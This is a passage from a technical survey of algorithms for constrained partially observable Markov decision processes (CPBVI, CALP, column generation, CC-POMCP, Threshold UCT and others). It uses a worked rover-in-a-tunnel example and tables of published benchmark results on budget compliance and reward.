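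CPBVI divides the remaining allowance among the possible observations in proportion to their probabilities, so the agent has the same allowance whatever it observes. Finding the best division would require considering all the observations together, and the number of combinations grows too fast. For the tunnel with a budget of 2, the proportional division happens to be optimal, because the best policy has an expected cost of 2 after either reading. With a budget of 1, the same rule would have the rover enter A after half of its "clear" readings and an eighth of its "rocky" ones, and earn 5.875. The best policy uses the whole budget on "clear" readings and earns 7.

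In the alarm problem, CPBVI with 500 sampled pairs easily planned more than ten steps ahead. Its running time was roughly proportional to the number of steps, and its policy came close to the exact one. Kim and colleagues also tested it on a dialogue system that sells tickets between three cities and mishears the user 20% of the time. The model has 1,945 hidden states. Each turn has a reward of −1, and a wrong ticket has a cost of 1. With tighter budgets on wrong tickets, the system asked more questions before issuing a ticket.

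CPBVI estimates costs from the sampled beliefs, so its policy can exceed the budget, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Where a violation would be serious, they suggest replacing the estimates with upper bounds on cost, but they do not use this variant in their experiments.

### CALP: planning on a finite set of beliefs

The algorithm of Poupart and colleagues, called CALP, returns to the occupancy program and makes it finite by approximation. It works as follows:

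1. The solver starts with a small set of beliefs. The set contains the initial belief and all corner beliefs, each of which puts probability 1 on a single state.
2. For each belief in the set, each action and each observation, the solver computes the next belief by Bayes' rule. If that belief is outside the set, the solver writes it as a weighted average of beliefs inside. The corner beliefs ensure that such an average exists, and a small linear program picks the one that puts its weight on nearby beliefs.
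3. The solver uses the weights as transition probabilities, as if the agent moved at random to one of the beliefs in the average, and solves the occupancy program on the finite set.
4. The solution becomes a finite-state controller with one node per belief. In each node the agent draws an action from π(a | b), and after the observation it draws the next node according to the interpolation weights.
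5. The solver computes the controller's true expected reward and cost from a system of linear equations, which track how often the controller is in each node while the world is in each hidden state.
6. The solver adds beliefs that the current policy can reach in one step, starting with those furthest from the set, and repeats the process until the program's value and the controller's true reward are close enough.

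The fifth step is necessary because the belief attached to a node no longer reflects the agent's evidence when the agent reaches that node. With the controller, the agent does not have to compute beliefs during the mission. Poupart and colleagues recommend such controllers for smartphones and embedded systems.

In the tunnel problem, the states have to record whether the rover has taken its reading, so before the set grows, only corner beliefs can represent the beliefs after the reading. Interpolation then treats a 0.8 belief in rocks as an 80% chance of being certain there are rocks and a 20% chance of being certain there are none. As a result, the program plans as if the sensor were never wrong. Under a budget of 2, the program's value is 8.2, the reward the rover would earn if it could see the rocks.

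The controller has to use the real sensor. After a "rocky" reading, it moves to the node for certain rocks with probability 0.8 and to the node for a clear tunnel with probability 0.2. The rover enters A 40% of the time at the first node and always at the second. Overall, it enters A after 52% of "rocky" readings and 88% of "clear" ones. The true expected cost is 2.96, almost one and a half times the budget.

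Two theorems in the paper describe this behaviour in general. Theorem 1 states that the program's value is never below the reward of the best policy within the budget. The proof fixes the multipliers, which leaves an ordinary POMDP whose value is a convex function of the belief. The average of its values at surrounding beliefs is therefore at least its value at the belief between them. Interpolation in effect gives the planner information that the agent will not have, and extra information cannot lower the best achievable value.

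Poupart and colleagues use two extreme cases to prove that the controller's true cost may be higher or lower than the budget (Theorem 2). If cost equals reward, the program overestimates both, and a suboptimal policy that seems to use the whole budget stays below it. If cost is the negative of reward, the program underestimates the cost and the policy exceeds the budget. Safety costs often resemble the second case, because better information about a hazard makes it easier to avoid.

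Because the true cost is known, the solver can correct an overrun by giving the program a lower, artificial budget. It uses binary search to find the artificial budget at which the true cost equals the real budget. For the tunnel, an artificial budget of about 0.59 brings the true cost down to 2, but the reward is then 7.35, less than the best policy's 7.75. The search can fail. If the real budget were 1, even an artificial budget of zero would leave a true cost of 1.6, because the controller would still move to the "clear tunnel" node after a fifth of its "rocky" readings. The solver would first have to enlarge its set of beliefs. Once that set contains 0.2 and 0.8, the program for the tunnel is exact.

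The repair also matters for the stopping rule. A third theorem, with an informal proof, states that CALP converges to a nearly optimal policy as the set grows. The proof assumes that the controller's true reward cannot exceed the optimum, but this holds only for controllers within the budget. In the tunnel, the unrepaired controller earns a true reward of 8.2 by taking too much risk. This equals the program's value, so a solver that checked only the gap between the two would stop with a policy whose cost is 2.96.

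Poupart and colleagues compared CALP with CPBVI on nine problems, with about 1,000 seconds for each. They lowered the budget artificially wherever CALP's policy exceeded it. The rewards below are exact up to rounding for CALP and averages over 1,000 simulated runs for CPBVI.

| Problem | Hidden states | CPBVI reward | CALP reward | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toy | 3 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
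| qcd (alarm) | 3 | −0.402 | −0.427 | −0.427 |
| ncity (tickets) | 1,945 | −2.81 | −2.51 | −2.51 |
| iff | 104 | −5.03 | 2.87 | 9.93 |
| query.s3 | 27 | none found | 543 | 551 |
| query.s4 | 81 | none found | 547 | 607 |
| tiger-grid | 36 | none found | 0.000 | 2.49 |
| machine | 256 | none found | 58.9 | 65.0 |
| milos-aaai97 | 20 | none found | 45.2 | 52.9 |

In five problems CPBVI found no policy within the budget, because it could not complete enough iterations to plan far enough ahead. On the alarm problem, CPBVI's small lead is within its simulation error, and it took 1,002 seconds while CALP took 2.1. The ticket problem has by far the most states, yet CALP solved it to within rounding, so the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. In tiger-grid and iff the upper bound is far above the reward, and the results don't show whether the policy is poor or the bound is loose.

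### Grid-based programs

Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, keep the occupancy program but choose the interpolation weights differently. Their method, ITLP, uses a fixed grid of usually 200 points over the belief space. CALP puts the weight on nearby points, whereas ITLP picks the weights that give the lowest interpolated value, which makes the upper bound as tight as the grid allows. The weights and values depend on each other, so for an infinite horizon the solver recomputes both until they stop changing. It does this for the problem without the budget constraint, and the weights don't depend on cost.

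The resulting policies often exceed the budget. Helmeczi and colleagues measured the overruns in 10,000 simulated runs, without the binary search used to correct them. In one test, the tiger problem, the agent faces two doors. Opening one earns a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. Opening either door has a cost of 1, and listening for the tiger has a cost of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that opens a door at every step incurs a total cost of 10, so a budget of 11.5 leaves little room for listening. ITLP's policy exceeded this budget by 28% and had a reward of −39, while CALP's policy stayed within it and had a reward of −329. ITLP's linear program had predicted a reward of −292, so its policy behaved very differently in simulation than in the program.

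ITLP did better on other problems. In a model of a shop website that chooses which products to show, CALP exceeded all three budgets by 12% to 20%, and ITLP by at most about 5%. In an 11-cell maze, ITLP earned between 0.68 and 1.14 depending on the budget and exceeded one budget by 2.3%, while CALP earned about −0.14 under every budget. However, ITLP's iterations are slow. In a 129-state problem where a robot searches for valuable rocks, computing the transition probabilities took ITLP 4,609 seconds and CALP 104.

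A finer grid does not reliably prevent overruns. In a problem of choosing which of two servers to query, adding grid points generally narrowed the range of budgets that ITLP exceeded but slightly widened it for CALP. A designer who uses either program therefore has to check the policy's cost afterwards.

It is easy to add further requirements to the grid programs, such as a ban on choosing actions at random. Helmeczi and colleagues give the example of medicine, where doctors generally may not choose at random between treatments for identical patients. Yes-or-no variables for each action at each grid point restrict the policy to one action there. Over a finite horizon, this reduced the reward very little in four of the six test problems, because the agent could spread its costly actions over different time steps. Over an infinite horizon, the policy cannot depend on the time step, and many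 policies lost a substantial part of their reward. The yes-or-no variables also make the program harder to solve. With a horizon of 20 and a limit of 1,000 seconds, the solver ran out of time for 23 of 100 budgets in the tiger problem, which has only two hidden states.

### Column generation

CALP and ITLP calculate costs from an approximate model of how beliefs change, which is why their policies can exceed the budget. The method of Walraven and Spaan avoids this by working with whole policies whose costs it knows exactly. They build on a 2000 proposal by Yost and Washburn. The linear program has one variable x(π) for each deterministic policy π, the probability that the agent uses that policy for the entire run. If V(π) and C(π) are the policy's expected reward and cost, the solver maximises

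Σ V(π) x(π)

subject to

Σ C(π) x(π) ≤ c

Σ x(π) = 1, x(π) ≥ 0

A finite horizon allows only finitely many policies, but there are too many to list. With one agent and one budget, an optimal solution needs at most two of them. Column generation starts with a single policy, usually the one with the lowest expected cost, and adds others in rounds. In each round, the solver uses a linear program to find the best mixture of the policies it has so far. The dual of this program gives a multiplier λ, the extra reward that one more unit of budget would allow. The solver then runs a standard POMDP algorithm on the unconstrained problem with reward R − λC and adds the resulting policy to the linear program. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the optimum, λc + max(V(π) − λC(π)).

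For the tunnel with a budget of 2, three rounds are enough:

| Round | Policies so far | Reward of best mixture | Price λ | Best policy at that price | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always B | 4 | 0 | Always A | 10 |
| 2 | Always B, always A | 6.4 | 1.2 | A only after a "clear" reading | 8.2 |
| 3 | All three | 7.75 | 0.75 | No improvement | 7.75 |

The final mixture uses "A only after a clear reading" with probability 3/4 and "always A" with probability 1/4. After each reading, the rover takes each action with the same probability as under the occupancy program, but it makes its random choice before the mission instead of after the reading. If it draws "always A", the mission's expected cost is 5 from the start, so the budget of 2 holds only as an average over the draw.

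Walraven and Spaan prove that if the solver finds an optimal policy for every intermediate POMDP, the method stops only at an optimal solution and does so in finitely many rounds. Finding these optimal policies is rarely practical, so their own algorithm, CGCP, uses a point-based solver and converts its result into a policy graph. Each node of the graph prescribes one action, and each observation leads to one fixed next node. The conversion can change the policy, because the agent may reach a node with a different belief from the one the solver used to build it. But the solver can compute the graph's expected reward and cost exactly by working backwards from the last step.

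With this exact evaluation, a poor point-based solution adds a poor policy to the program and lowers the reward, but the program still uses that policy's true cost. If the model is correct and the first policy is within the budget, every mixture the solver produces therefore meets the budget, even if the designer stops the solver early. Approximation does remove the guarantee of optimality. The upper bound then comes from the point-based solver and may stay above the reward.

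Kim and colleagues warn that CPBVI's policies can violate the cost constraint, while column generation uses exact costs in its constraint. The original papers therefore support the opposite of a table in Helmeczi and colleagues' literature review, which lists CPBVI as producing feasible policies and column generation as not producing them.

Walraven and Spaan tested CGCP against a finite-horizon version of CALP in robot navigation. The robot had ten steps to reach a goal worth 1,000, with a budget of one to four on the expected number of moves. Both methods solved the two smallest mazes optimally in under a second. With a budget of four moves in a larger maze, Maze20, CGCP earned 182 and CALP 62, and CGCP's upper bound showed that no policy could earn more than 197. CALP's reward there fell from 68 to 62 when the budget rose from three moves to four, although a larger budget cannot reduce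 the best possible reward. In the hardest maze, Hallway, CGCP earned 240 and CALP 89, but CGCP's upper bound was 342, so its policy may be far from optimal.

Column generation also extends to several agents that act independently and share one budget. Once the price is fixed, the solver can handle each agent's problem separately and in parallel. At most one agent needs to randomise. Walraven and Spaan planned 24 steps of maintenance for up to six bridges whose condition the road authority cannot observe directly. With six bridges and a budget of a fifth of what unconstrained maintenance would cost, the reward was within about 0.2% of the upper bound. In two of the 20 maintenance problems, the reported expected cost was about 0.01% above the limit, small enough to be a numerical error. The realised costs varied much more, with a standard deviation of 82 around an average of 572 in the six-bridge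 case.

Ho and colleagues list two further offline methods from 2022, one by Kalagarla and colleagues and one by Wray and Czuprynski. Wray and Czuprynski's method improves a controller by gradient ascent, repeatedly making small adjustments in the direction that raises its value. They apply it to a robot that monitors patients at home and reminds them to take medication. Helmeczi and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo tree search for problems too large for their own linear programs. It simulates possible futures from the agent's current belief, so it does not need a complete policy before the mission starts.

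## Solving for an expected-cost budget during execution

With Monte Carlo tree search, the agent searches for perhaps a second, acts, receives an observation and searches again. The planner works only on situations the agent can still reach, so it can handle problems with millions of hidden states. But the designer has no finished policy whose expected cost they could check before the mission.

### Searching over histories

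The standard algorithm of this kind for ordinary POMDPs is POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. It builds a tree whose nodes are histories. In the summary of POMCP in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), each node holds a visit count, an estimate of the reward still to come and a set of sampled hidden states, or particles, that approximates the belief. One simulation works as follows:

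1. The planner draws a hidden state from the particles at the root, which is the agent's current history.
2. It moves down the tree. At each history h it picks the action with the highest Q_R(h, a) + κ √(log N(h) / N(h, a)), and a simulator returns the next state, an observation and a reward.
3. When it reaches a history outside the tree, it adds that history and finishes the run with a simple default policy.
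4. It updates the averages along the path with the rewards that followed.

Q_R(h, a) is the average reward of the simulations that took action a at h, N counts simulations, and κ is a constant. The square root is large for actions that have rarely been tried, so the planner keeps testing them while spending most of its time on the promising ones. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward. It then moves to the child node that matches the real observation, and that node's particles become the new belief.

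In the tunnel problem, about 500 of 1,000 simulations start with rocks in tunnel A. The sensor wrongly reads "clear" in about 100 of these and correctly reads "clear" in about 400 of the others. A fifth of the particles at the "clear" node therefore have rocks, which matches the belief of 0.2 from Bayes' rule. The planner estimates this belief without calculating any probabilities, because it only needs a simulator to sample from.

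POMCP does not account for cost. Recording the average cost Q_C(h, a) as well, and forbidding any action whose average exceeds the budget, works badly. Early averages come mostly from the default policy, which may incur high costs, so the planner can end up forbidding every action, including those that a good policy would take safely. The rule also never randomizes between actions, although the best policy under a budget may need to.

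### A multiplier that changes during the search

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP, which adapts POMCP to cost budgets. The "CC" stands for cost-constrained, whereas in CC-POMDP it stands for chance-constrained. CC-POMCP does not bound the probability of a violation.

The algorithm builds on the dual of the linear program from offline planning. For any fixed Lagrange multiplier λ, the dual reduces to an ordinary POMDP with reward R − λC. The correct λ minimises

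f(λ) = V_λ(b₀) + λc

where V_λ is the optimal value of that POMDP and c is the budget. Lee and colleagues prove that f is convex and consists of straight pieces. For the tunnel with a budget of 2, f equals 10 − 3λ until λ reaches 0.75, then 7 + λ until λ reaches 3, and 4 + 2λ beyond that. Its minimum is 7.75, the reward of the best policy.

On each piece, the slope of f is the budget minus the expected cost of the best policy for that λ. The planner can therefore walk downhill with the update

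λ ← λ + α (V_C − c)

where V_C is that policy's expected cost and α is a step size. If the policy costs too much, λ rises. If the policy leaves part of the budget unused, λ falls. For the tunnel, starting from λ = 0 with α = 0.1, the rover always enters A, at a cost of 5, so λ climbs to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. It now enters only after a "clear" reading, at a cost of 1, and λ drops to 0.8 and 0.7 before it jumps to 1.0. Smaller and smaller steps bring it to 0.75.

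Solving a POMDP for every value of λ would take far too long. CC-POMCP runs a single simulation per update instead:

1. The planner runs one POMCP simulation, choosing actions by Q_R(h, a) − λQ_C(h, a) plus the exploration term.
2. At the root h₀, it finds the action a with the highest Q_R − λQ_C, this time without the exploration term.
3. It sets λ ← λ + α (Q_C(h₀, a) − c) and keeps the result between zero and a fixed ceiling.
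4. It repeats these steps until time runs out, and the agent then acts on the final estimates.

Q_C averages over all simulations so far, so it still reflects choices the planner made under earlier values of λ. If λ starts far too low, high-cost simulations stay in the average long after λ has risen.

### Mixing near-tied actions

For the tunnel with a budget of 2, A and B are tied after a "rocky" reading at the correct λ, and the best policy mixes them. But sampling noise means that two estimates will almost never be exactly equal, so CC-POMCP collects all actions whose combined value is close to the best, with a tolerance that shrinks as the visit counts grow. A small linear program then chooses their probabilities wᵢ. With one cost function, it minimises

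λ (ξ⁺ + ξ⁻)

subject to

Σ wᵢ Q_C(h, aᵢ) = c + ξ⁺ − ξ⁻

Σ wᵢ = 1, with wᵢ, ξ⁺ and ξ⁻ all at least zero

Here ξ⁺ is the amount by which the mixture exceeds the budget, and ξ⁻ is the amount by which it falls below it. After a "rocky" reading with 2 units of the cost budget left, A has an expected cost of 8 and B has an expected cost of 0. The program gives A a weight of one quarter, as in the best policy.

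The program is designed to use the budget exactly, because a positive λ at the optimum means that the constraint is binding. It therefore penalizes an overrun no more than an equal amount of unused budget. If only one action is on the list, the agent takes it whatever its estimated cost. Only λ then limits the cost, and it may still be far from its correct value when time runs out.

### Carrying the budget forward

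After every real action, the planner needs a new budget for its next search. In the pseudocode of Lee and colleagues, the admissible cost becomes

c′ = [ c − π(a | h) c̄(h, a) − Σ π(a′ | h) Q_C(h, a′) ] / ( γ π(a | h) )

where a is the action that the agent took, c̄(h, a) is its average immediate cost, and the sum runs over the other actions in the mixture. The formula sets aside the cost that the policy had planned for the actions it did not draw, pays for the current step and rescales the remainder. When the policy is deterministic, this is the same as the rule in CPBVI, (c − c̄) / γ.

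The formula does not include the observation, so for the tunnel with a budget of 1, as under CPBVI, the rover has the same allowance after either reading and earns 5.875 instead of 7.

Ignoring the observation can also cause an overrun. Suppose that in half of all missions a rockfall forces the rover to incur a cost of 4, while in the other half it may take a tempting shortcut that costs 2. The rockfalls alone use up an expected-cost budget of 2, so the rover has to skip the shortcut. The formula, however, leaves an allowance of 2 in both cases. The rover then takes the shortcut when it can, which brings its average cost to 3. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) calls the update unsound for this reason and gives its own counterexample.

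The prose of Lee and colleagues' paper describes a different rule, in which the planner follows the real action and observation down the tree and takes the expected cost at that node as the new budget. This budget does depend on the observation. The rover would get 2 after a "clear" reading and 0 after a "rocky" one. The rule assumes that the expected cost at the node is exact, which requires infinitely many simulations, but a node that follows an unlikely observation may have had only a few.

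### The convergence theorem

Lee and colleagues show that the update of λ converges if the planner solves each intermediate POMDP exactly and uses suitably shrinking steps. Their theorem for the tree search is weaker. It assumes that the planner resets the search tree after each update of λ and runs more and more simulations between updates, whereas the published pseudocode keeps the tree and updates λ after every simulation. It also assumes that after t simulations the estimated cost at the root differs from the cost of the best policy for the current λ by at most M log t / t, for some constant M.

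Under these assumptions, with probability 1 as t goes to infinity, either the next update moves λ in the right direction or the policy's cost is within the same margin of the budget. The assumption about estimated costs is hardest to satisfy near the correct λ. At λ = 0.75, the rover's policies with costs of 5 and 1 have equal combined value, so nothing makes the search settle on either.

The theorem does not bound the cost of a policy found after one second of search. In the published reviews of *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (2018), one referee's main objection was that a budget is equivalent to a weighted reward only for an optimal policy, which POMCP cannot find in limited time. The same referee took the constraints to be hard limits that a run must never break, such as a drone's battery. No C-POMDP algorithm guarantees that, since the budget applies to an average, but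 the objection about limited search applies to the average too. According to *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), an iterative method of this type would have to project each intermediate solution onto the set of solutions that satisfy the constraint to guarantee compliance at any time.

### Why a zero budget falls outside the theory

The ceiling on λ comes from a condition called strict feasibility. Some policy must have an expected cost of at most c − τ, where τ is greater than zero. Then the correct multiplier satisfies

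λ ≤ (R_max − R_min) / ( τ (1 − γ) )

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step. The argument takes a few lines. The policy with slack τ earns at least R_min / (1 − γ) in total, so f(λ) is at least R_min / (1 − γ) + λτ. At the correct λ, f equals the reward of the best policy within the budget, which is at most R_max / (1 − γ). Subtracting one from the other gives the bound. The reviews refer to an earlier version with R_max alone in the numerator, which one referee pointed out was valid only for non-negative rewards.

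In the tunnel problem, the policy that always takes B has zero expected cost, so τ can be as large as the budget c. Total reward lies between 4 and 10, so the ceiling is 6/c, which is 3 for a budget of 2 and 600 for a budget of 0.01. With a budget of zero, strict feasibility would require a policy with negative expected cost. This is impossible when costs are non-negative, so there is no ceiling, and the theory does not cover almost-sure safety.

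A suitable multiplier may still exist. In the original tunnel problem, any λ above 3 keeps the rover out of A. But no finite λ enforces a budget of zero if tunnel B is blocked, waiting outside earns nothing, and the rover may take as many free readings as it likes. Each additional "clear" reading divides the odds of rocks by four. At λ = 1,000, entering A beats waiting forever once "clear" readings outnumber "rocky" ones by five, and at λ = 1,000,000, a lead of ten is enough. A lead of any size has a positive probability, so for every finite λ the rover may enter A while some risk of rocks remains.

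The update also has a problem when the budget is zero. Q_C − c can then never be negative, so λ never falls, and every costly action the planner tries raises it further. A designer can cap λ, but this brings back the hand-picked penalty that the budget was meant to replace. A mission that starts with a positive budget can run into the same problem if its admissible cost drops to zero during execution.

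### Results on Rocksample and Pong

Lee and colleagues began with the small problem in which an agent should act at once with probability 0.95 and never act otherwise. CC-POMCP converged to this randomised policy, while the naive search that forbids high-cost actions converged to the best deterministic policy.

The next test was Rocksample, in which a rover on a grid has to find out which rocks are valuable, collect them and leave. Checking a rock costs 1, as does any step with a negative reward, and the budget is 1. The offline solver CALP had ten minutes for each problem.

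| Grid size, number of rocks | Hidden states | CALP cost | Naive search cost | CC-POMCP cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 | 3,201 | 0.78 | 12.74 | 0.79 |
| 7 × 7, 8 | 12,544 | 1.20 | 13.92 | 0.56 |
| 11 × 11, 11 | 247,808 | no result | 15.29 | 0.09 |
| 15 × 15, 15 | 7,372,800 | no result | 16.27 | 0.69 |

On the smallest grid, CC-POMCP needed more than two seconds of search per action to get about as much reward as CALP. On the next grid, it got more reward than CALP and stayed within the budget, which CALP exceeded. The naive search acted almost at random. On the 11 × 11 grid, CC-POMCP used less than a tenth of its budget, which suggests it was too cautious, although the experiment has no upper bound on reward for comparison.

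A referee who liked the algorithm found these tests disappointing. The uncertainty about one rock is almost independent of the uncertainty about another, so Rocksample amounts to many small, easy POMDPs joined by a routing problem. The referee would have preferred something like oil exploration, where each test well also gives information about its neighbours. The results therefore show that CC-POMCP can handle a very large number of states, but they provide much less evidence of how it handles correlated uncertainty.

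The other large test was the Atari game Pong, with the console's 1,024 bits of memory as the state. The agent could see all of them, so this was a constrained MDP. The cost was 0 with the paddle near the centre, 1 in the zones on either side and 2 near the edges. The agent had to balance scoring points against keeping the paddle near the centre.

| Budget | CC-POMCP cost | CC-POMCP points | Opponent's points |
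|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no effect) | 133.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 20.7 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2 | 20.1 |

At budgets of 100 and 50, which left room to trade off reward and cost, CC-POMCP's cost almost exactly matched the budget and it still won easily. It was least reliable at 20, the tightest budget, which it exceeded by 27%, or about 5.4, well outside the reported margin of error of 1.25. The naive search had a cost of about 130 at every budget of 50 or less and lost nearly every point.

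### Continuous spaces and pessimistic costs

If observations are continuous, such as a distance from a laser sensor, no two simulations receive the same observation. Every simulation then creates a new node just below the root, and the tree never gets deeper. Progressive widening solves this by limiting a node to about k Nᵅ children after N visits, where k is positive and α is between 0 and 1. With k = 1 and α = 1/2, a node with 10,000 visits has about 100 children. When a node is at its limit, the planner revisits an existing child. The same limit works for continuous actions.

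In *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (2023), Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues test two algorithms of this kind, which three of them had developed earlier. CPOMCPOW simulates individual hidden states, as CC-POMCP does, and CPFT-DPW simulates whole beliefs, each represented by a set of particles. Both adjust λ the way CC-POMCP does.

Averaging makes the cost estimates in such trees pessimistic. Suppose the rover has settled on tunnel B, but the search still tries tunnel A in 10% of its simulations to explore. The average cost at the root is then 0.5, although the rover's actual policy has zero cost. With a budget of 0.1, the planner raises λ to correct an overrun that will never occur. In a tree with a fixed set of actions, the share of exploration eventually shrinks towards zero. Progressive widening slows this decline because it keeps adding untried actions.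 A planner can instead pass the lowest action cost up the tree, but that estimate is optimistic, since the agent may prefer a higher-cost action for its reward.

### Planning with high-level options

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes combining reward and safety in one tree search as a fundamental challenge for online solvers. Moving part of the work on safety out of the search can make this easier. Jamgochian and colleagues do this with options, which are ready-made controllers that each run for many steps, such as "drive towards the light until the position is certain enough". Their algorithm, COBeTS, searches over sequences of options and uses the same kind of multiplier.

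Options make the tree much smaller. With A actions, O observations and T steps, a full tree has on the order of (AO)ᵀ branches. If options last τ steps and branch as widely as single actions, the exponent falls to T/τ. For AO = 10, T = 12 and τ = 4, the tree has about a thousand branches instead of a trillion.

COBeTS can also guarantee that the whole plan meets the budget after any number of simulations, provided every option keeps its expected cost within the allowance it receives. Before each choice, the algorithm sets this allowance by subtracting the expected costs so far from the budget and rescaling the remainder for the discount. The condition is demanding because an option may receive an allowance of zero and must still respect it. The designer therefore has to solve the hard part of the safety problem when writing the options' controllers. Without such options, the algorithm satisfies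 the constraint only in the limit of infinitely many simulations.

The LightDark test problem shows the advantage. A robot starts near position 2 on a line, unsure of its exact position, and should stop at the origin. It can see well only near position 10, and it incurs a cost above position 12. With a budget of 0.1, it can't take a step of 10 straight away, because about half of its possible starting points would put it above 12.

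| Problem | COBeTS reward | CPFT-DPW reward | CPOMCPOW reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 68.6 | 5.9 | −9.2 |
| Carbon storage | 3.40 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Robot with a bump sensor | 5.73 | −4.76 | −3.76 |
| Robot with a laser sensor | 5.23 | −4.57 | −4.55 |

All three algorithms stayed within the budget on average, except CPOMCPOW in the carbon storage problem, where the budget was one millionth. In the two robot problems, the algorithms without options couldn't search far enough ahead to find the goal and wandered to avoid risk. The comparison favours COBeTS because people had written its options for these problems. In a further LightDark test, where all the options were safe from the starting belief, COBeTS met the budget even with very few simulations, while CPFT-DPW needed more.

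### A multiplier at each history

CC-POMCP uses one λ for the entire tree. Stocco and colleagues argue that this makes the search short-sighted, because the best plan may need to take risks at one step and avoid them at the next, while a single λ favors plans that are risky throughout if it is low or cautious throughout if it is high. Their variant, CC-POMCP+, stores a separate λ(h) at each history, initialized to the parent node's value. During a simulation, the planner passes the remaining budget down the tree, updating it to (c − c̄) / γ after each step, and each node adjusts its λ(h) according to whether the costs below it exceed that budget.

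Whether the search misses the best plan depends on whether the budget limits the expected cost or the cost of every run. Suppose the budget is 1 and three plans have costs of 0, 1 and 3 and rewards of 2, 4 and 10. No value of λ makes the middle plan the best. But a mixture that uses the third plan a third of the time and the first plan otherwise also has an average cost of 1, and it earns an average reward of 4.67. In general, under an expected-cost budget, some mixture of plans that are each optimal for some λ does at least as well as any plan that is optimal for no λ. The middle plan is preferable only if every run must stay within the budget, since a third of the runs under the mixture cost 3.

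The experiments of Stocco and colleagues reflect this. They measured the share of runs that went over the cost budget, a share that a C-POMDP does not limit. In the table, "single" means one multiplier per tree and "local" means one at each history. They used CC-POMCP for the tiger problem and CPOMCPOW for the others.

| Problem and budget | Multiplier | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
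|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 0.9 | single | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Tiger, 0.9 | local | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| LightDark, 0.1 | single | 30.3 | 0.092 | 10% |
| LightDark, 0.1 | local | 28.0 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Carbon storage, 0 | single | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Carbon storage, 0 | local | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

In the tiger problem, the original CC-POMCP opened a door immediately and went over budget in most runs, while CC-POMCP+ listened for the tiger first. But CC-POMCP's average cost was within the limit and its reward was much higher, so it was the better planner by the definition of a C-POMDP, although CC-POMCP+ was better for an operator who cares about individual runs. The local multipliers in effect reapply the constraint at every history, and Stocco and colleagues suggest that their method could be used for the recursively constrained POMDPs of Ho and colleagues.

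The LightDark results support the claim about search more clearly. There the local multipliers reduced the average cost by about four fifths, with a small and statistically uncertain loss of reward. They also concentrated the search more on the best first move, a step of 5, which received 63% of the simulations instead of 49%. The robot chose that move in 82% of runs instead of 65%. CPOMCPOW with a single multiplier earned 30.3 here but −9.2 in the COBeTS experiments on the same problem, which illustrates how much these planners depend on their settings.

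The carbon storage problem has a budget of zero, so any leak exceeds it. Carbon dioxide leaked in eight of ten runs with one method and nine of ten with the other, though the leaks were tiny on average. A planner that holds the average cost to a thousandth can still exceed a zero budget in most runs. Stocco and colleagues also acknowledge that separate multipliers may take longer to converge, and that their method has no guarantee when the search stops early. The remaining budget they pass down the tree is the same for every observation, a weakness it shares with CC-POMCP's formula.

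### Keeping the whole trade-off curve

Besides the unsound budget update, Kurečka and colleagues object that CC-POMCP relies on a single multiplier λ, which can represent only one exchange rate between reward and cost. Until λ converges, all simulations follow policies that are too cautious or too risky, so the planner collects data about the wrong policies. Their algorithm, Threshold UCT, replaces the multiplier with an estimated Pareto curve stored at each node. The curve gives the highest reward achievable for each level of expected cost.

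For the tunnel, the curve after a "clear" reading runs from a cost of 0 and a reward of 4 to a cost of 2 and a reward of 10. After a "rocky" reading, it starts at the same point and ends at a cost of 8 and a reward of 10. Combining the two curves with equal weights gives a curve at the root with corners at (0, 4), (1, 7) and (5, 10), which correspond to the three deterministic policies in the earlier table. A budget of 2 lies a quarter of the way from the second corner to the third, so the best reward is 7.75.

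To choose an action, the planner finds the corners on either side of the budget and mixes the actions that lead to them. After acting, it looks up how the chosen point on the curve divides the cost among the possible outcomes, and the share for the outcome that occurred becomes the new budget. With a budget of 1, the rover gets 2 after a "clear" reading and 0 after a "rocky" one, and it earns the full 7. The curves come from the best combinations of actions rather than averages over everything the planner tried, so exploration does not inflate the costs as it does in CC-POMCP.

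Kurečka and colleagues compared the algorithms on mazes with gold and traps and on a model of Manhattan traffic, where a vehicle may accept or refuse requests for maintenance. They ran 300 trials for each of about 4,000 combinations of maps and settings. In the small mazes, CC-POMCP stayed within the budget less often than Threshold UCT and earned less reward. In the larger problems it was at least as safe, but only because it attempted so little. In Manhattan it refused almost all requests, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much reward. Threshold UCT's average cost was within the budget in about 74% of the Manhattan settings. In every Manhattan setting, a statistical test ruled out an expected cost more than 0.05 above the budget.

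These were fully observed problems, so the results do not show how Threshold UCT would perform with hidden states. With hidden states, the nodes would be histories and the outcomes would be observations, as in POMCP. Updating the curves takes longer than updating averages, and in the small mazes the planner completed only about a third as many simulations as CC-POMCP in the same time. Threshold UCT also needs the probability of each outcome, which it can estimate from visit counts. With many possible observations, most nodes would have few visits, so both the probabilities and the curves would be rough.

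The algorithm's own theorem requires only that some policy has an expected cost at or below the budget, so it applies even when the budget is zero. For any margin ε above zero, some number of simulations per action keeps the expected cost at or below the budget plus ε. The theorem does not specify that number, and its guarantee always allows some excess over the budget. If damage costs 10 and ε is 0.01, one mission in a thousand may still hit the rocks under a budget of zero.

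## What an expected-cost budget allows after a bad observation

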